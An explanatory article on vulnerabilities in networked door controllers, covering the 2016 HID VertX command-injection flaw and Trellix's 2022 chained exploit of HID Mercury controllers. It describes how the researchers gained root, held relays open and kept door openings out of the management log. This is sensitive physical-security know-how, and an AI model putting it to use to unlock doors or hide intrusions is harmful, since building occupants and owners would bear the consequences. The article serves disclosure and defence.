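# Vulnerabilities in networked door controllers and access management software

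## How a networked system decides to open a door

An electronic access control system uses computers, locks and sensors to control who can pass through a building's doors and when. Offices, airports, power plants and data centers use these systems instead of metal keys. A lost key may mean replacing the lock, but an administrator can cancel a lost badge from a desk. However, the lock now depends on software. A small computer near the door (the door controller, or panel) switches the lock, and a central computer (the management server) sends the controller its settings over a network. Both can contain programming errors, and researchers have used such errors to open doors without a badge. Trellix's *A Door Isn’t a Door When It’s Ajar*, an account by a security company's research team, ends with a test door unlocking on a command from a few hundred miles away. What an attacker gains from a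 flaw depends heavily on which part of the system contains it.

### The parts and their jobs

Stanford University's *Access Control Enterprise System (ACES)*, an explainer for people choosing door equipment, divides a large system into three pieces: the equipment at the door, the controller and the server. Brennan (2024), in *The Basics of Physical Access Control*, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Electronic Security Systems* (2025), the design criteria for American military buildings, go into more detail. Their lists come down to roughly these parts:

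| Part | Usual place | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Badge (credential) | With its holder | Carries a number or digital certificate that identifies the holder; a key fob or phone can do the same |
| Reader | Beside the door, on the outside | Reads the badge and passes the data to the controller |
| Door controller (panel) | Inside the protected area | Checks the badge data against a stored list and switches the lock |
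| Relay | On the controller's circuit board | Connects or cuts the electric current to the lock |
| Lock | In the door or its frame | Holds the door shut |
| Door-position sensor | In the door frame | Reports whether the door is open or closed |
| Exit-request device | On the inside of the door | Signals that someone is leaving; it may be a push bar, a button or a motion sensor |
| Management server | In a server room or the cloud | Runs the software with which staff add people, set permissions and watch alarms |
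| Database | On the server | Holds the people, badges, permissions and past events |

A reader is mounted on the public side of the wall, where anyone with a screwdriver can reach it, and in many systems it doesn't check credentials. *Hands-Free Lockpicking*, by Stockenreitner and Schober, describes a system made by the lock company dormakaba in which a reader on a coaxial cable only relays what it reads to the controller, which makes the decision and contains the switch that carries it out. (A reader on RS-485 cabling takes part in the check.) Stockenreitner and Schober therefore stress that installers should put the controller inside the area it protects.

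The controller can be small. HID's installation manual for its Mercury LP1502 (2022) describes a bare circuit board, eight inches by six, with a network port, four relays, connections for two readers, and eight inputs for door sensors, exit buttons and alarm contacts. In the simplest wiring, an input reports only "open" or "closed". If the installer adds two resistors to the circuit, the controller can also distinguish a closed door from a shorted wire, and an open door from a cut wire.

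### One badge read

An employee holds a badge to the reader at a server room door. The reader powers the badge's chip, and the chip sends back its data. On a simple card, this is a fixed number. Better cards must first answer a cryptographic challenge, which can't be done with only a copy of the number. The reader then sends the badge data to the controller as a string of ones and zeros.

The controller looks up the number in its access list, which records which doors each badge may open and when. The badge must be on the list and active, and its holder must have permission for this door at this hour. Some sites add conditions. The Department of Defense criteria describe a PIN that the system requires only at night and on weekends, and an anti-passback rule, which bars a badge that has entered an area from entering again until it has left. This rule stops people from handing a badge back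 to a friend outside. If any condition fails, the door stays locked and the controller records a refusal.

If they all hold, the controller briefly switches the relay. An electric strike, the part of the door frame that catches the latch, typically needs power to release it, so the relay connects the current. A magnetic lock is an electromagnet that holds the door while current flows, so the relay interrupts the current. HID's manual gives the wiring for both.

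Nothing after the relay checks for a badge. The lock responds only to current, so it also opens if a fault or an intruder switches the relay.

When the employee pulls the door open, the door-position sensor changes state. The system treats the opening as normal because the controller has just granted entry. A door opened without a valid badge or an exit request sets off a "forced open" alarm, and a door left open sets off a "held open" alarm. The controller records the badge, the door and the time, and sends the record to the server, where a guard can view it.

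The employee needs no badge to leave through most doors. The exit-request device briefly suspends the door alarm, so the rest of the system treats the opening door as someone leaving rather than breaking in. On some doors the same signal also releases the lock, which creates a weakness unrelated to the network. The U.S. Department of Defense warns that when a motion sensor inside releases a magnetic lock, someone walking past can unlock the door without intending to leave, and a person outside who hears the click can walk in.

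### One change of permission

Now suppose the employee moves to another team and should no longer enter the server room. An administrator opens the employee's record on a workstation and removes the permission. The management software writes the change to the database, and the server sends the new settings over the network to the controller at that door. The controller stores them in its own memory. The next time the employee scans the badge, the controller finds no permission and the door stays shut.

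In the traditional order described in the Secure Technology Alliance's *Physical Access Control*, an operator verifies a new staff member's identity and enrolls a badge, and the system then downloads the badge data and privileges to the controllers. Only after that does the person use the badge at a door reader. Permissions are usually grouped into "access levels", each combining certain doors with certain hours. A company might have one for cleaners and another for network engineers. HID's LP1502 controller supports up to 255 access levels for each cardholder, according to its datasheet (2022).

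In the dormakaba system, Stockenreitner and Schober found that the network interface through which the server sends a new configuration to a controller also accepts a command to release a lock immediately. Such a command has ordinary uses, such as letting in a visitor whom a guard has recognized on camera. A controller can also unlock doors on a schedule. Brennan gives the example of a building's entrance doors, which the controller unlocks at the start of the business day and locks again at the end.

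*Physical Access Control Systems 101*, a guide for American federal agencies, compares standalone systems, which serve one site and typically have no link to the agency's main network, with enterprise systems, which cover many sites and are linked to it. Agencies with standalone systems reported delays in transferring and terminating badges, more data-entry errors, and logs that nobody could compare across sites. Connecting door systems to a network keeps a dismissed employee's badge from still working at a second building, but it also gives an intruder on another machine a possible route to the doors.

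### Why controllers keep their own copy of the list

In older designs, a central computer made the decisions. The U.S. Department of Defense's *UFC 4-021-02NF*, an earlier set of criteria, typically places this computer in the dispatch center. If every badge read had to travel there and back, a broken cable or a server restart would stop every door in the building from responding to badges. Modern systems avoid this by copying the access list into the controllers. The department's 2025 criteria call this arrangement "distributed intelligence" and describe its major benefit as the controller's ability to keep processing badge reads while its link to the central computer is down.

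The copies can be large. The LP1502 connects directly to only two readers, but according to HID's datasheet it can store 240,000 cardholders and 50,000 events. That is enough for everyone at a large company and for weeks of traffic through a moderately busy pair of doors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Factors to Consider When Choosing the Right Equipment* describes the same principle, in which controllers keep access rights and event records in memory that survives a loss of power, and the system can run for a long time without the server.

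Data stored on the controller can also be lost. The LP1502 uses a small lithium battery, which HID advises owners to replace every year, to preserve its clock and part of its data. The clock matters because permissions depend on the time of day. If the controller finds at startup that the battery-backed memory is corrupt, it erases everything it holds, and the server has to send the whole configuration again. A controller can therefore run for a good while without its server, but may need it to recover from a fault like this.

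A second drawback is that the copy goes out of date. A controller that has lost its link keeps using the last list it received, so it will admit someone dismissed after the link failed and refuse someone hired since then.

An attacker can target the controllers as well as the server, because each controller holds a working copy of the access list and sometimes much more. The database on the dormakaba controller contained card numbers, any PINs in use, the device's complete configuration and its local administrator's password. The local copies also mean that taking only the server offline does not open the doors or stop badges from working. It mainly prevents guards from monitoring the system and administrators from changing it.

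### Locks without power, and the way out

Electric locks are classified by what they do when the power fails. NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from the American medical research agency, gives the standard definitions. A fail-safe lock is unlocked when it has no power, and a fail-secure lock is locked. Equivalently, as Greene explains in *Fail safe vs. fail secure*, a fail-safe product uses power to lock, and a fail-secure product uses power to unlock.

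"Fail-safe" and "fail-secure" describe whether a door is unlocked or locked from the outside, the side with the key or reader, when the power fails. People often misread the terms as describing whether those inside can get out. On a door with panic hardware, the horizontal push bar common on exit doors, pushing the bar retracts the latch mechanically. iDigHardware's *Fail Secure Electrified Hardware* (2023) explains that this works with either kind of electric lock. A fail-secure door can therefore keep intruders out and still let everyone leave in a blackout. For this reason, NIH recommends fail-secure locks for most doors, with exceptions where rescuers need to get in quickly.

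Doors need a free way out in case of fire, when people cannot wait for a badge reader and may be facing a door they have never used. The U.S. Department of Defense notes that in the United States most doors on an escape route have to unlock in the direction of escape during a fire. A lock with a mechanical handle or push bar meets this requirement without the computer. A magnetic lock has no latch to retract, so designers have to link it to the fire alarm, and the department's criteria also require an exit button that cuts power to the magnet directly. A button wired this way works even if the controller has crashed or someone else has taken control of it.

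Prisons, hospitals and some other high-security buildings need not unlock automatically, and NIH mentions doors that stay electrically locked from the inside until someone scans a badge. HID advises in its manual against relying on the LP1502 in such places and says the board should control exits only from areas that have another way out.

A fail-safe door can stay locked when an attacker crashes its controller, if the lock draws its power from a separate supply. In the wiring that HID describes as typical, when the relay is at rest, a magnetic lock receives current and a strike does not, and both doors stay locked from the outside. Other wiring could give another result. A blackout does release a magnetic lock once any backup power runs out. The Department of Defense calls magnetic locks the designer's last choice, partly because a power failure leaves an unstaffed site open.

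### One maker's boards under many names

The name on a controller often belongs to a company that did not design it. HID's Mercury division makes circuit boards that other firms, known as OEM partners, sell under their own brands with their own management software. The LenelS2 panel that Trellix studied was a Mercury board. Wavestore sells a Mercury-based controller with the same capacity of 240,000 cardholders and a larger event memory of 500,000 entries (Wavestore, 2025). BluBØX's *Mercury Hardware Data Sheets* puts the number of manufacturers using Mercury hardware at more than 20, though BluBØX sells the boards and has a commercial interest in a high count. A flaw in a Mercury board can therefore affect products that seem unrelated, and a building's owner may not recognize the name in the warning.

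### The vocabulary of flaws

Published warnings about these products use a few technical terms. Firmware is the software stored in a device such as a controller, which the owner updates by installing a new version from the maker. Root is the account with complete control of a device that runs Linux, so an intruder with root access can change anything the controller's software can, including the software itself. An unauthenticated flaw is one that anyone who can reach the device over the network can exploit without logging in.

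A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is the public label for a single flaw, made up of "CVE", a year and a number. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. The published score normally describes the flaw in general and does not account for what a particular door protects or how hard the controller is to reach in a particular building.

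### What an attacker might change

An intruder who gains control of a controller or a server can interfere with the relay, the access list, or the log, or stop the system from working. Switching the relay is the most direct method because it unlocks the door without a badge. But someone has to be at the door to open it, and because the system hadn't granted entry, the door-position sensor will normally set off a "forced open" alarm.

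Altering the access list is slower and harder to notice. A badge that the intruder has added passes every check, the sensor gives no alarm, and the log entry looks like an ordinary employee arriving for work. A change made on the server can spread to every controller, while one made on a single controller affects only that controller's doors, and the next full download from the server may erase it.

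Tampering with the log removes the evidence that investigators would look for afterwards, but it does not open a door. Removing that evidence is harder once the controller has sent its records to the server, because the server then holds a second copy.

Finally, an attacker can stop the system from working by crashing a controller or erasing its memory. With fail-secure locks and the usual wiring, the doors stay locked. Badges stop working at that controller's doors and its alarms no longer reach the guards, who have to go to the doors with keys until someone restores the device.

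## The HID VertX flaw: a status-light command that gave full control

In March 2016 Ricky Lawshae, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, disclosed a flaw that gave an intruder all of these powers at once. It affected VertX and EDGE, two lines of door controllers made by HID, and was in a feature that makes a small light on the controller blink. Anyone who could send the controller a message could use that feature to run commands on it from the root account, without a password. HID already had a fix ready, so the case is now mostly of historical interest. The programming error is one of the simplest in this field, and it would have done much less harm without two other weaknesses in the same program.

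### A service for finding controllers

An installer who connects new controllers to a network has to tell the management server where each one is. HID's controllers ran a small program, the discovery service, that saved most of this work. According to *Let Me Get That Door for You* (Lawshae, 2016), the server sends a broadcast to every device on the local network, and each controller replies with its hardware address, device type, firmware version and name, such as "North Exterior Door".

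The service required no login, probably for convenience, since a new controller does not yet share a password with the server. But the service kept running after installation and replied to any machine that sent the right kind of message. A stranger on the network could learn which controllers were there, which doors they served and how old their software was.

This was public knowledge well before 2016. *Identifying and Querying HID VertX Controllers On The Network* (Antoniewicz, 2011) included a short program that could find VertX controllers, read such details from them, and make a status light start or stop blinking. Antoniewicz did not report that the blink request could do anything else.

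Lawshae could see no reason for a discovery service to control a light. One plausible use is to help a technician in a wiring closet tell identical boxes apart by making one of them blink.

### How a blink request became a command

The controllers ran Linux, and a small separate program blinked the light. A blink request contained the number of times the light should flash. The discovery service put this number after the blink program's name in a line of text and passed the line to the shell, the part of Linux that interprets and runs written commands.

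If the request contained only a number, the shell ran the blink program and the light flashed. But the discovery service never checked that the value was a number. The shell interprets some characters as the end of one command or the start of another, so a sender could use them to add their own command, and the shell would run that too.

Suppose a hotel's night porter carries out whatever is written on a slip of paper. Each slip reads "Number of times to ring the bell: ___", and visitors fill in the blank. One visitor writes "two, then leave the side gate open". The porter cannot tell which words came from the hotel and which from the visitor, and so rings the bell twice and leaves the gate open.

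Programmers call this error command injection. *CWE-78*, an entry in MITRE's public catalog of software weaknesses, defines it as building all or part of an operating-system command from input that an outsider can influence, without neutralizing special elements that could change what the command does. A device avoids the flaw if it never puts outside text into a command or if it reliably makes those elements harmless.

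MITRE distinguishes two forms of command injection. In the first, the programmer means to run a single fixed program and lets outsiders supply only a detail, such as the blink count. In the second, outside text determines the entire command. The VertX programmers made the first mistake, which looks milder, by overlooking what else the supplied value might contain. An attacker doesn't need to crash anything or overwrite memory in either form, because the shell is working as designed.

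The remedies are also well known. A programmer can start the blink program through a function that takes the program's name and its arguments separately, so that no shell interprets the text, or can reject any input that doesn't have the expected form. MITRE warns that such checks don't work in every case, because some fields, such as an email's subject line, may legitimately contain punctuation. Here, a rule that accepts only digits would have been enough, because a blink count never contains punctuation.

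In July 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI urged manufacturers to eliminate command injection. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* calls this type of flaw preventable but still prevalent. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025) ranks the types of error behind flaws that attackers are known to have used. Command injection comes first, with 20 flaws, and missing authentication for a critical function comes fourth, with 11. The VertX discovery service had both weaknesses, and Trellix later found command injection in HID's Mercury controllers as well.

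### What root access added

The discovery service ran as root, so the shell it started, and any command an attacker injected into it, also ran as root. In October 2011, Antoniewicz (2011) had already published a tool for reading and changing the badge records on one VertX model. The tool required root access, which the flaw Lawshae found provided without a password.

According to Lawshae, an attacker could permanently unlock any door on the controller and prevent the management server from locking it again. The post doesn't explain how, but the server relies on the controller to lock doors, and an intruder with root access can stop the software that carries out the server's commands.

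Steve Povolny, a manager at Trend Micro, described a break-in to the trade publication MeriTalk in which one person sits at a keyboard while another waits at the door. He said the attacker could then cover their tracks on every affected device.

The number of doors at risk depended on the model. An EDGE controller serves a single door. The largest VertX model, the V1000, connects up to 32 smaller door units and handles access decisions for up to 64 readers, according to HID. Lawshae warned that an attacker could use a broadcast to open every door on the network at once. Broadcasts normally stop at the edge of the local network, so one would reach only the vulnerable controllers on that segment, which might cover a whole building or part of one.

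In IPVM's *Anybody hear anything more on this?*, a discussion on a website that covers security equipment, an analyst objected that the published accounts showed researchers making a light blink but never opening a door. That is a fair description of the public evidence in 2016, but a weak reason to doubt the danger, because root access includes control of the lock. Genetec's *ZDI-16-223* (2016), a notice from a company whose management software works with these controllers, warned customers that an attacker could unlock all the doors on a device. The analyst also objected that an attacker must first get onto the controllers' network. This objection is stronger, and it applies to most flaws in door controllers.

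### Three faults in one program

The discovery service required no login, didn't check its input, and had more privilege than it needed. If HID had fixed only one of these faults, the result would have depended greatly on which one.

If HID had only added the input check, the blink request would have accepted only digits. Anyone on the network could still have listed the controllers, read the door names and made the lights flash, which would have been a nuisance and some help in planning a break-in, but would not have opened any doors. The check was probably the easiest repair, and it is the only one that removes the injection itself. However, it fixes only one mistake, and anyone on the network could have used another of the same kind in the same program to gain root access.

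A login requirement would have stopped an intruder who had reached the network but had no password. Anyone with a password, such as a technician or a former contractor whose account nobody had closed, could still have used the injection. Some of these people could already open doors through the ordinary software, but root access would have let them do more, such as alter the controller's record of what they had done. A login is also awkward for a service meant to find controllers that nobody has set up yet. HID could have kept strangers from exploiting the flaw by requiring a login only for the blink request and leaving discovery open.

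With a restricted account instead of root, strangers could still have run commands on the controller, but the damage would have depended on what the account could access. If it could operate little more than the status light, they could not have directly controlled the relay or changed the access list. They could still have used the controller to look for a second flaw that led to root, or to attack other machines on the network. MITRE accordingly treats excess privilege as something that makes command injection worse, and rates confining a vulnerable program as only a limited defense.

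The severity score can be recalculated for each case. Zero Day Initiative's *HID VertX/Edge discoveryd Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2016), the official advisory, gives the flaw 10.0, the maximum. The score uses version 2 of CVSS, which combines how easily an attacker can use a flaw with how much the attacker gains. These are the results if one fault changes and everything else stays the same:

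| Change to the discovery service | CVSS version 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (the flaw as disclosed) | 10.0 |
| One login required | 9.0 |
| Restricted account, so that the attacker gains only partial control | 7.5 |
| Input checked, so that the service only reveals information | 5.0 |

The order matches the analysis for the input check, but the score understates how much requiring a login helps. A login requirement lowers the score by only one point, although most people who get onto an office network have no password for the door controllers.

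### Disclosure through a closed channel

The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro program, collects reports of flaws and passes them to manufacturers before publishing them. According to its advisory, which credits Lawshae, the flaw was reported to HID on February 25, 2016. The program published the advisory 32 days later, on March 28. In a statement included in SecurityWeek's *Hackers Can Remotely Unlock Doors via Flaw in HID Controllers*, HID called the case an example of positive collaboration with researchers.

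According to Lawshae, TippingPoint, a product that filters network traffic, had been blocking attacks on this flaw since September 22, 2015. Its customers therefore had protection about five months before HID received the report, according to the advisory's timeline. Neither Lawshae's post nor the advisory explains the gap.

HID sold these controllers through what it called a "closed" channel of development partners, companies that combined HID's hardware with their own software. It posted the fix on a password-protected website for those partners and told them about it in a newsletter and in an email to the site's registered users. A building's owner would normally hear of the problem only if a partner or installer passed the message on. The advisory also lists no CVE identifier, so an owner who checked equipment against CVE lists could easily have missed the flaw.

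Genetec quickly passed the message on in a notice dated April 4. The notice covers two generations of hardware, the legacy VertX and EDGE controllers and the newer EVO line, each of which needed its own patch. The EVO patch was installed like an ordinary firmware upgrade. For the legacy hardware, a technician had to log in to each controller and replace the discovery program by hand. Some devices needed a general firmware upgrade before they could be patched.

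HID told SecurityWeek that the flaw existed in older products and affected a small portion of its customers. The company gave no figure, and because it is one of the world's largest makers of access control equipment, even a small portion could mean a great many doors. "Older" is also generous, since Genetec's notice includes the EVO line and Lawshae called VertX and EDGE HID's two flagship lines. HID was right to stress that its readers were not affected, but an HID reader beside a door does not show which controller is behind the wall.

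Lawshae had not been able to verify the fix and did not know how fast it would reach customers. By May 2016, other researchers had written code that could identify vulnerable controllers, but Trend Micro knew of no attacks (*Threat Update on Remote Root Vulnerability in HID Door Controllers*, 2016). Since July 2018, a public toolkit for security testers has included a module for the flaw, credited to Lawshae, coldfusion39 and bcoles (2018). Unpatched controllers have therefore become easier to attack, because an intruder no longer has to work out the flaw independently.

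### VertX controllers still in service

Chawla, a product manager at the access control company Genea, writes that HID announced in 2020 that it would phase out the VertX line. The reseller CDW's page *HID VertX EVO V1000* lists that model as discontinued on July 13, 2023. HID's online catalog, *Controllers*, still shows products under the VertX, VertX EVO and EDGE EVO names.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the VertX and EDGE controllers still in service, or of those that never received the patch. In its article, Genea offers to replace the main controller in existing VertX systems, which suggests that enough remain in use to make advertising worthwhile, but Genea sells the replacements and gives no number. Door controllers also tend to stay in use for as long as they work, and in an article Chawla answers readers who ask why they should change something that isn't broken.

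Owners usually replace VertX with HID's Aero line. HID describes the Aero X1100 as a direct replacement for two VertX EVO controllers, the V1000 and the V2000, and the X1100 works with existing VertX door modules. A building may therefore still have many boxes labeled VertX but no longer have the 2016 flaw, because those modules connect to the main controller and have no network address of their own. The product profile *HID Aero™ Controllers* states that Aero uses Mercury technology, so owners who switch to Aero move to the controller family in which Trellix found flaws.

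## The HID Mercury flaws and the remote unlocking demonstration

In 2022 two researchers at Trellix, Steve Povolny and Sam Quinn, opened a door by hacking its controller and filmed it, a demonstration missing from the public evidence on VertX. They found eight flaws in door controllers made by HID's Mercury division and combined two of them to gain root access over a network. They then wrote a program to work the lock, had an installer build a full-size door to test it on, and watched what the management server recorded. Trellix announced the work in June and published the details in three posts that August.

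### A secondhand controller

The controller was an LNL-4420, which Mercury made and LenelS2 sold under its own name. LenelS2 was then a subsidiary of the air-conditioning company Carrier. Trellix chose the controller partly because it was on a list of products approved for the American government, but that approval turned out to cover physical security, not cybersecurity. The board can control 64 other devices, typically the modules that readers plug into. LenelS2 had recently retired the model in favor of the X4420, which Trellix calls nearly identical and which had the same flaws.

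Povolny and Quinn bought their board on eBay for a few hundred dollars. It came without OnGuard, LenelS2's management software, which only licensed installers supply, so they started with the hardware. Circuit boards often keep the electrical contacts that engineers use for testing during manufacture. This board had one set that carried the controller's startup messages and another that gave direct control of the processor. The researchers used both to get root access to their own board and then copy its firmware.

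An intruder would not have to repeat this work in the target building. The researchers needed the firmware to look for flaws, but every controller running the same version has the same flaws. An attacker can exploit the ones they found over the network, without ever touching the board.

Once the firmware was on an ordinary computer, Povolny and Quinn could run parts of it without risking their only board. They also tried fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and waiting for it to crash. In three hours, the fuzzing tool recorded more than 750,000 crashes and counted 169,348 of them as distinct. The researchers compared these and found that only two were distinct, both in a part of the software they already knew to be faulty. Reading the code and testing by hand had been more productive.

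### Eight flaws in one small website

The controller runs a website where technicians set options such as its network address and security certificates. OnGuard sends the settings for badges, schedules and doors over a separate connection, so they don't appear on the website. But the website runs on the same small computer as the software that controls the doors, and all eight flaws were in the website.

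The table groups the flaws by programming error. The scores come from the US government's advisory, CISA's *Carrier LenelS2 HID Mercury access panels*. The firmware versions come from *Multiple Vulnerabilities in HID Mercury Intelligent Controllers* (2022), a notice from Honeywell, which bought LenelS2 in 2024. Where the table lists two versions, the first applies to Mercury's LP boards and the second to the EP4502, the Mercury type that includes the LNL-4420.

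| Cause | CVE | What a sender could do | Login needed | CVSS score | Affected firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | CVE-2022-31479 | Run commands, mainly when the controller starts | No | 9.6 | Before 1.302 / 1.296 |
| Command injection | CVE-2022-31486 | Run commands | Yes | 8.8 | Before 1.303 / 1.297 |
| Buffer overflow | CVE-2022-31481 | Crash the controller or run code on it | No | 10.0 | Before 1.302 / 1.296 |
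| Buffer overflow | CVE-2022-31482 | Force a restart | No | 7.5 | Before 1.29 |
| Missing login check | CVE-2022-31480 | Load genuine firmware, which forces a restart | No | 7.5 | Before 1.302 / 1.296 |
| Missing login check | CVE-2022-31484 | Delete an account on the website | No | 7.5 | Before 1.29 |
| Missing login check | CVE-2022-31485 | Change the notes on the home page | No | 5.3 | Before 1.29 |
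| Unchecked file name | CVE-2022-31483 | Put a file anywhere on the controller | Yes | 9.1 | Before 1.271 |

Six of the eight flaws needed no login, although the website had a login page. More than 30 small programs ran the site, and each had to check whether the visitor had logged in. Some applied the visitor's change before checking, so a visitor without a valid login was sent to the login page but the change still took effect. One program never checked. Besides causing the three flaws in the "missing login check" rows, these errors exposed one of the injection flaws and both overflows to anyone on the network.

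The VertX discovery service hadn't checked its input at all. The Mercury website checked the controller's network name twice and still let a command through. The settings page allowed only letters, digits, dots and hyphens in a name. This was a good rule, but only the technician's browser enforced it, and a sender can write to the controller without using the browser's form. The controller's own check was looser, because it looked for forbidden characters and its list of them was incomplete. A list of permitted characters is safer because the program then rejects anything the programmer forgot to consider. CISA classes this flaw as a failed protection mechanism, while NIST's *CVE-2022-31479 Detail*, the entry in the American national vulnerability database, also lists it as command injection.

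A buffer overflow occurs when a program copies more data into memory than it has reserved room for, and the excess overwrites whatever comes next. Usually the program crashes, but if the sender has chosen the excess carefully, the processor may run it as instructions. The more serious of the two Mercury overflows was in the part of the firmware update code that should reject false updates. Mercury signs its updates digitally, and the controller verifies the signature before installing an update. However, the controller reserved a fixed amount of memory for the signature and relied on the uploaded file to give the signature's length, so an overlong signature overflowed that memory before the controller had verified anything.

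CVE-2022-31484, which Trellix labels "user modification", affects accounts on the controller's website, not badge holders. Deleting these accounts would not change who can open a door, but according to Honeywell it could lock technicians out until someone went to the board and set a switch. The file-name flaw is more powerful because an attacker could use it to replace system files and gain root access, but only after logging in to the website.

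### Disputed scores

Carrier told The Daily Swig, a security news site, that it disputed Trellix's scoring, which it called subjective and unrelated to the real risk in a system installed as the manufacturer requires. The published scores offer little support for the claim that Trellix's scoring was subjective. Trellix's June table and CISA's advisory agree on seven of the eight flaws. The exception is CVE-2022-31479, which Trellix scored at 9.0 and CISA scored higher, at 9.6. Carrier itself wrote the official record for CVE-2022-31480, and the copy in GCVE (2022), a public database of flaws, lists a score of 7.5, the same as Trellix's.

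The scores also contain smaller inconsistencies. Trellix and CISA both gave CVE-2022-31486 a score of 8.8 in June, but Trellix listed it at 9.1 in August. Honeywell's notice gives CVE-2022-31482 a score of 9.0, but the components printed beneath it work out to 7.5, so the 9.0 is probably a mistake.

Carrier's second complaint is fair, since a general score can't account for a firewall in a particular building. But the scores can also be too low, because they rate each flaw alone. CVE-2022-31482 is rated 7.5 for making a controller restart, but on older firmware an attacker could combine it with another flaw to get root access.

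### Why the attack needed two flaws

The injection flaw let an attacker plant a command in the controller's network name at any time, but the controller ran the command mainly at startup, when it used the name to request a network address. Because a controller may run for months without restarting, Povolny and Quinn wanted a second flaw that would let them restart it on demand.

On the firmware that came with the eBay board, the researchers used CVE-2022-31482, an overflow in a settings page of the controller's website, to trigger their planted command. That firmware restarted the controller whenever any program crashed, including a web page, so the overflow could force the restart they needed. The installer then supplied OnGuard, which let them update the board. The newer firmware restarted the controller only when an essential program crashed, so the overflow no longer caused a restart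 and the researchers had no way to trigger the command.

The update had also added a page for uploading firmware, the one that never checked for a login. An attacker could use it to force a restart in two ways. Uploading a genuine firmware file worked (CVE-2022-31480) but was slow. Overflowing the space for the signature (CVE-2022-31481) crashed an essential program, and the controller restarted at once. The final attack combined CVE-2022-31479, which planted the command, with CVE-2022-31481, which made the controller run it. The post about the demonstration mentions only a "forced reboot", but the previous post identifies the flaw, and The Daily Swig also reports that the researchers chained the two flaws.

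The attack therefore worked on the newest firmware available to Trellix at the time, so an owner who had installed every update would still have been vulnerable. Updating had at first increased the risk from this pair of flaws, because an update had added the page with the overflow. The CVE-2022-31480 record lists every version below 1.302 as affected on LP boards, and every version below 1.296 on the EP4502. That range is probably too broad, since according to Trellix the upload page did not exist in the older firmware.

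In June, Povolny told The Daily Swig that an attacker could highly likely manage with CVE-2022-31481 alone, given some effort. According to the August post, Trellix's researchers did get the single flaw to run their commands, without a restart, on a copy of the firmware running on an ordinary computer. On the real board, where many programs compete for memory, it was unreliable, so they went back to using two flaws. A patient attacker might have solved this problem.

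### From root access to the lock

Even with root access to the controller, the researchers had to find out how the board switches its relays before they could unlock a door. This took some time because they first looked in the wrong place.

Mercury's door software normally checks that a badge is valid before it sends an unlock request to a driver, the part of the operating system that controls a piece of hardware. The driver then switches the relay without repeating the badge checks. A program running as root can therefore send the same request and switch the relay without a valid badge.

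Povolny and Quinn wrote such a program. At first the relay opened only for an instant, because Mercury's software was still running and locked the door again. They then made their program repeat its request faster than Mercury's software could reverse it, which Trellix describes as effective but not elegant. After that, neither the access list nor the management server could control the door. If an administrator had noticed the problem and sent a "lock" command from OnGuard, the command would have gone to software that no longer controlled the relay.

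The program could also use the same method to keep the door shut when someone presented a valid badge, by holding the relay in the locked position. Trellix suggests that an intruder might use this to keep guards or maintenance staff away from part of a building. The researchers also discuss trapping people inside, but the mechanical handles and push bars described earlier make that less plausible.

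### The test door

The researchers twice hired Convergint, a company that installs LenelS2 systems. They first ordered a small cabinet containing a working system, on which they could hear the relay click. For the second order, a local door company built a seven-foot door on a movable platform, with a card reader and an exit device, and Convergint wired it like any other job. A researcher who wires a test door can easily leave out something that would have stopped the attack in a real building, but this setup included the position sensor, the exit device and the licensed management software.

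For the final test Quinn ran the attack from home, a few hundred miles from the lab, and the door clicked open.

The distance in the demonstration matters little, because a message that can reach a controller works about the same from the next room as from another state. Trellix owned the door, the controller and the network in its lab, and the posts describe no firewall that Quinn had to get past. The demonstration is strong evidence of what someone can do after reaching a vulnerable controller, but it doesn't show how hard it is to reach one. Povolny said that reaching one might be difficult in some installations and trivial in others. Quinn said in SecurityWeek's *Vulnerabilities in HID Mercury Access Controllers Allow Hackers to Unlock Doors* that controllers should sit behind a firewall and not be directly connected to the internet, but that some owners might not follow this practice.

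The attack also depended on the network, because the commands the researchers planted made the controller download the rest of their software from a machine they ran. This version of the attack fails partway if the network blocks door controllers from contacting unfamiliar machines, though an intruder who already controls a machine the controllers are allowed to contact could adapt it.

### Keeping the entry out of the log

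OnGuard's alarm window lists each badge the controller admits or refuses and each door held or forced open. When the researchers first opened their door by switching the relay directly, they set off the "forced open" alarm. An attacker who can open a door but can't prevent that alarm has perhaps a few minutes before a guard arrives.

The controller also reads the door sensor and reports to the server. With root access, Povolny and Quinn could interrupt its reports while the door opened and make the opening look like someone leaving, which the system did not log. The server received no alarm and no record of an entry. In 2016 Povolny, then at Trend Micro, had said that intruders on VertX controllers could cover their tracks. Six years later he did so on a Mercury controller, in a test with a real sensor and the vendor's own monitoring software.

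Trellix's method leaves a gap in the log. Adding false entries is a separate kind of attack that requires access to the server's records. A gap is harder for a guard to notice than an alarm, but an investigator who knows that someone was inside at three in the morning can find it suspicious that the log shows no door opening.

The researchers' claim that they could come and go "without any forensic evidence whatsoever" is too strong. They show that the door events never reached OnGuard, but their attack begins by restarting the controller, which interrupts its connection to the server, and they don't discuss whether OnGuard records this. The changed network name also stays on the controller unless the attacker restores it. Network equipment may have logged the unusual traffic, and a corridor camera that didn't depend on the controller would have filmed the person at the door. A door log is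 still good evidence of the entries it records, but this test makes it much weaker evidence that there were no others.

### What Trellix corrected

The first reports contained several errors, some of which still circulate. Trellix announced eight zero-day flaws, which are flaws the maker had no fix for when the researchers found them, and associated them with Carrier. After Carrier objected, Trellix reduced the number to four and attributed the flaws to HID Mercury. The Hacker News' *Industrial Access Control System from Carrier* (2022) includes a note with both corrections, but its headline still names Carrier.

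The miscount happened because the researchers' eBay board had outdated firmware. When they updated it, some of the flaws they had found disappeared. Mercury had already fixed CVE-2022-31482 through CVE-2022-31485. Trellix has since written that it should have built the complete, updated system first.

But an outsider could not have looked these four up, because they had no CVE identifiers. According to The Record's *Several zero-day vulnerabilities discovered in popular industrial control system*, Carrier said it had disclosed them behind a paywall, on a platform open only to customers. HID had announced the VertX fix through a similar closed channel. To its credit, Carrier then filed CVE records for all eight flaws, although none was in its own software, and Trellix praised its help in reaching HID.

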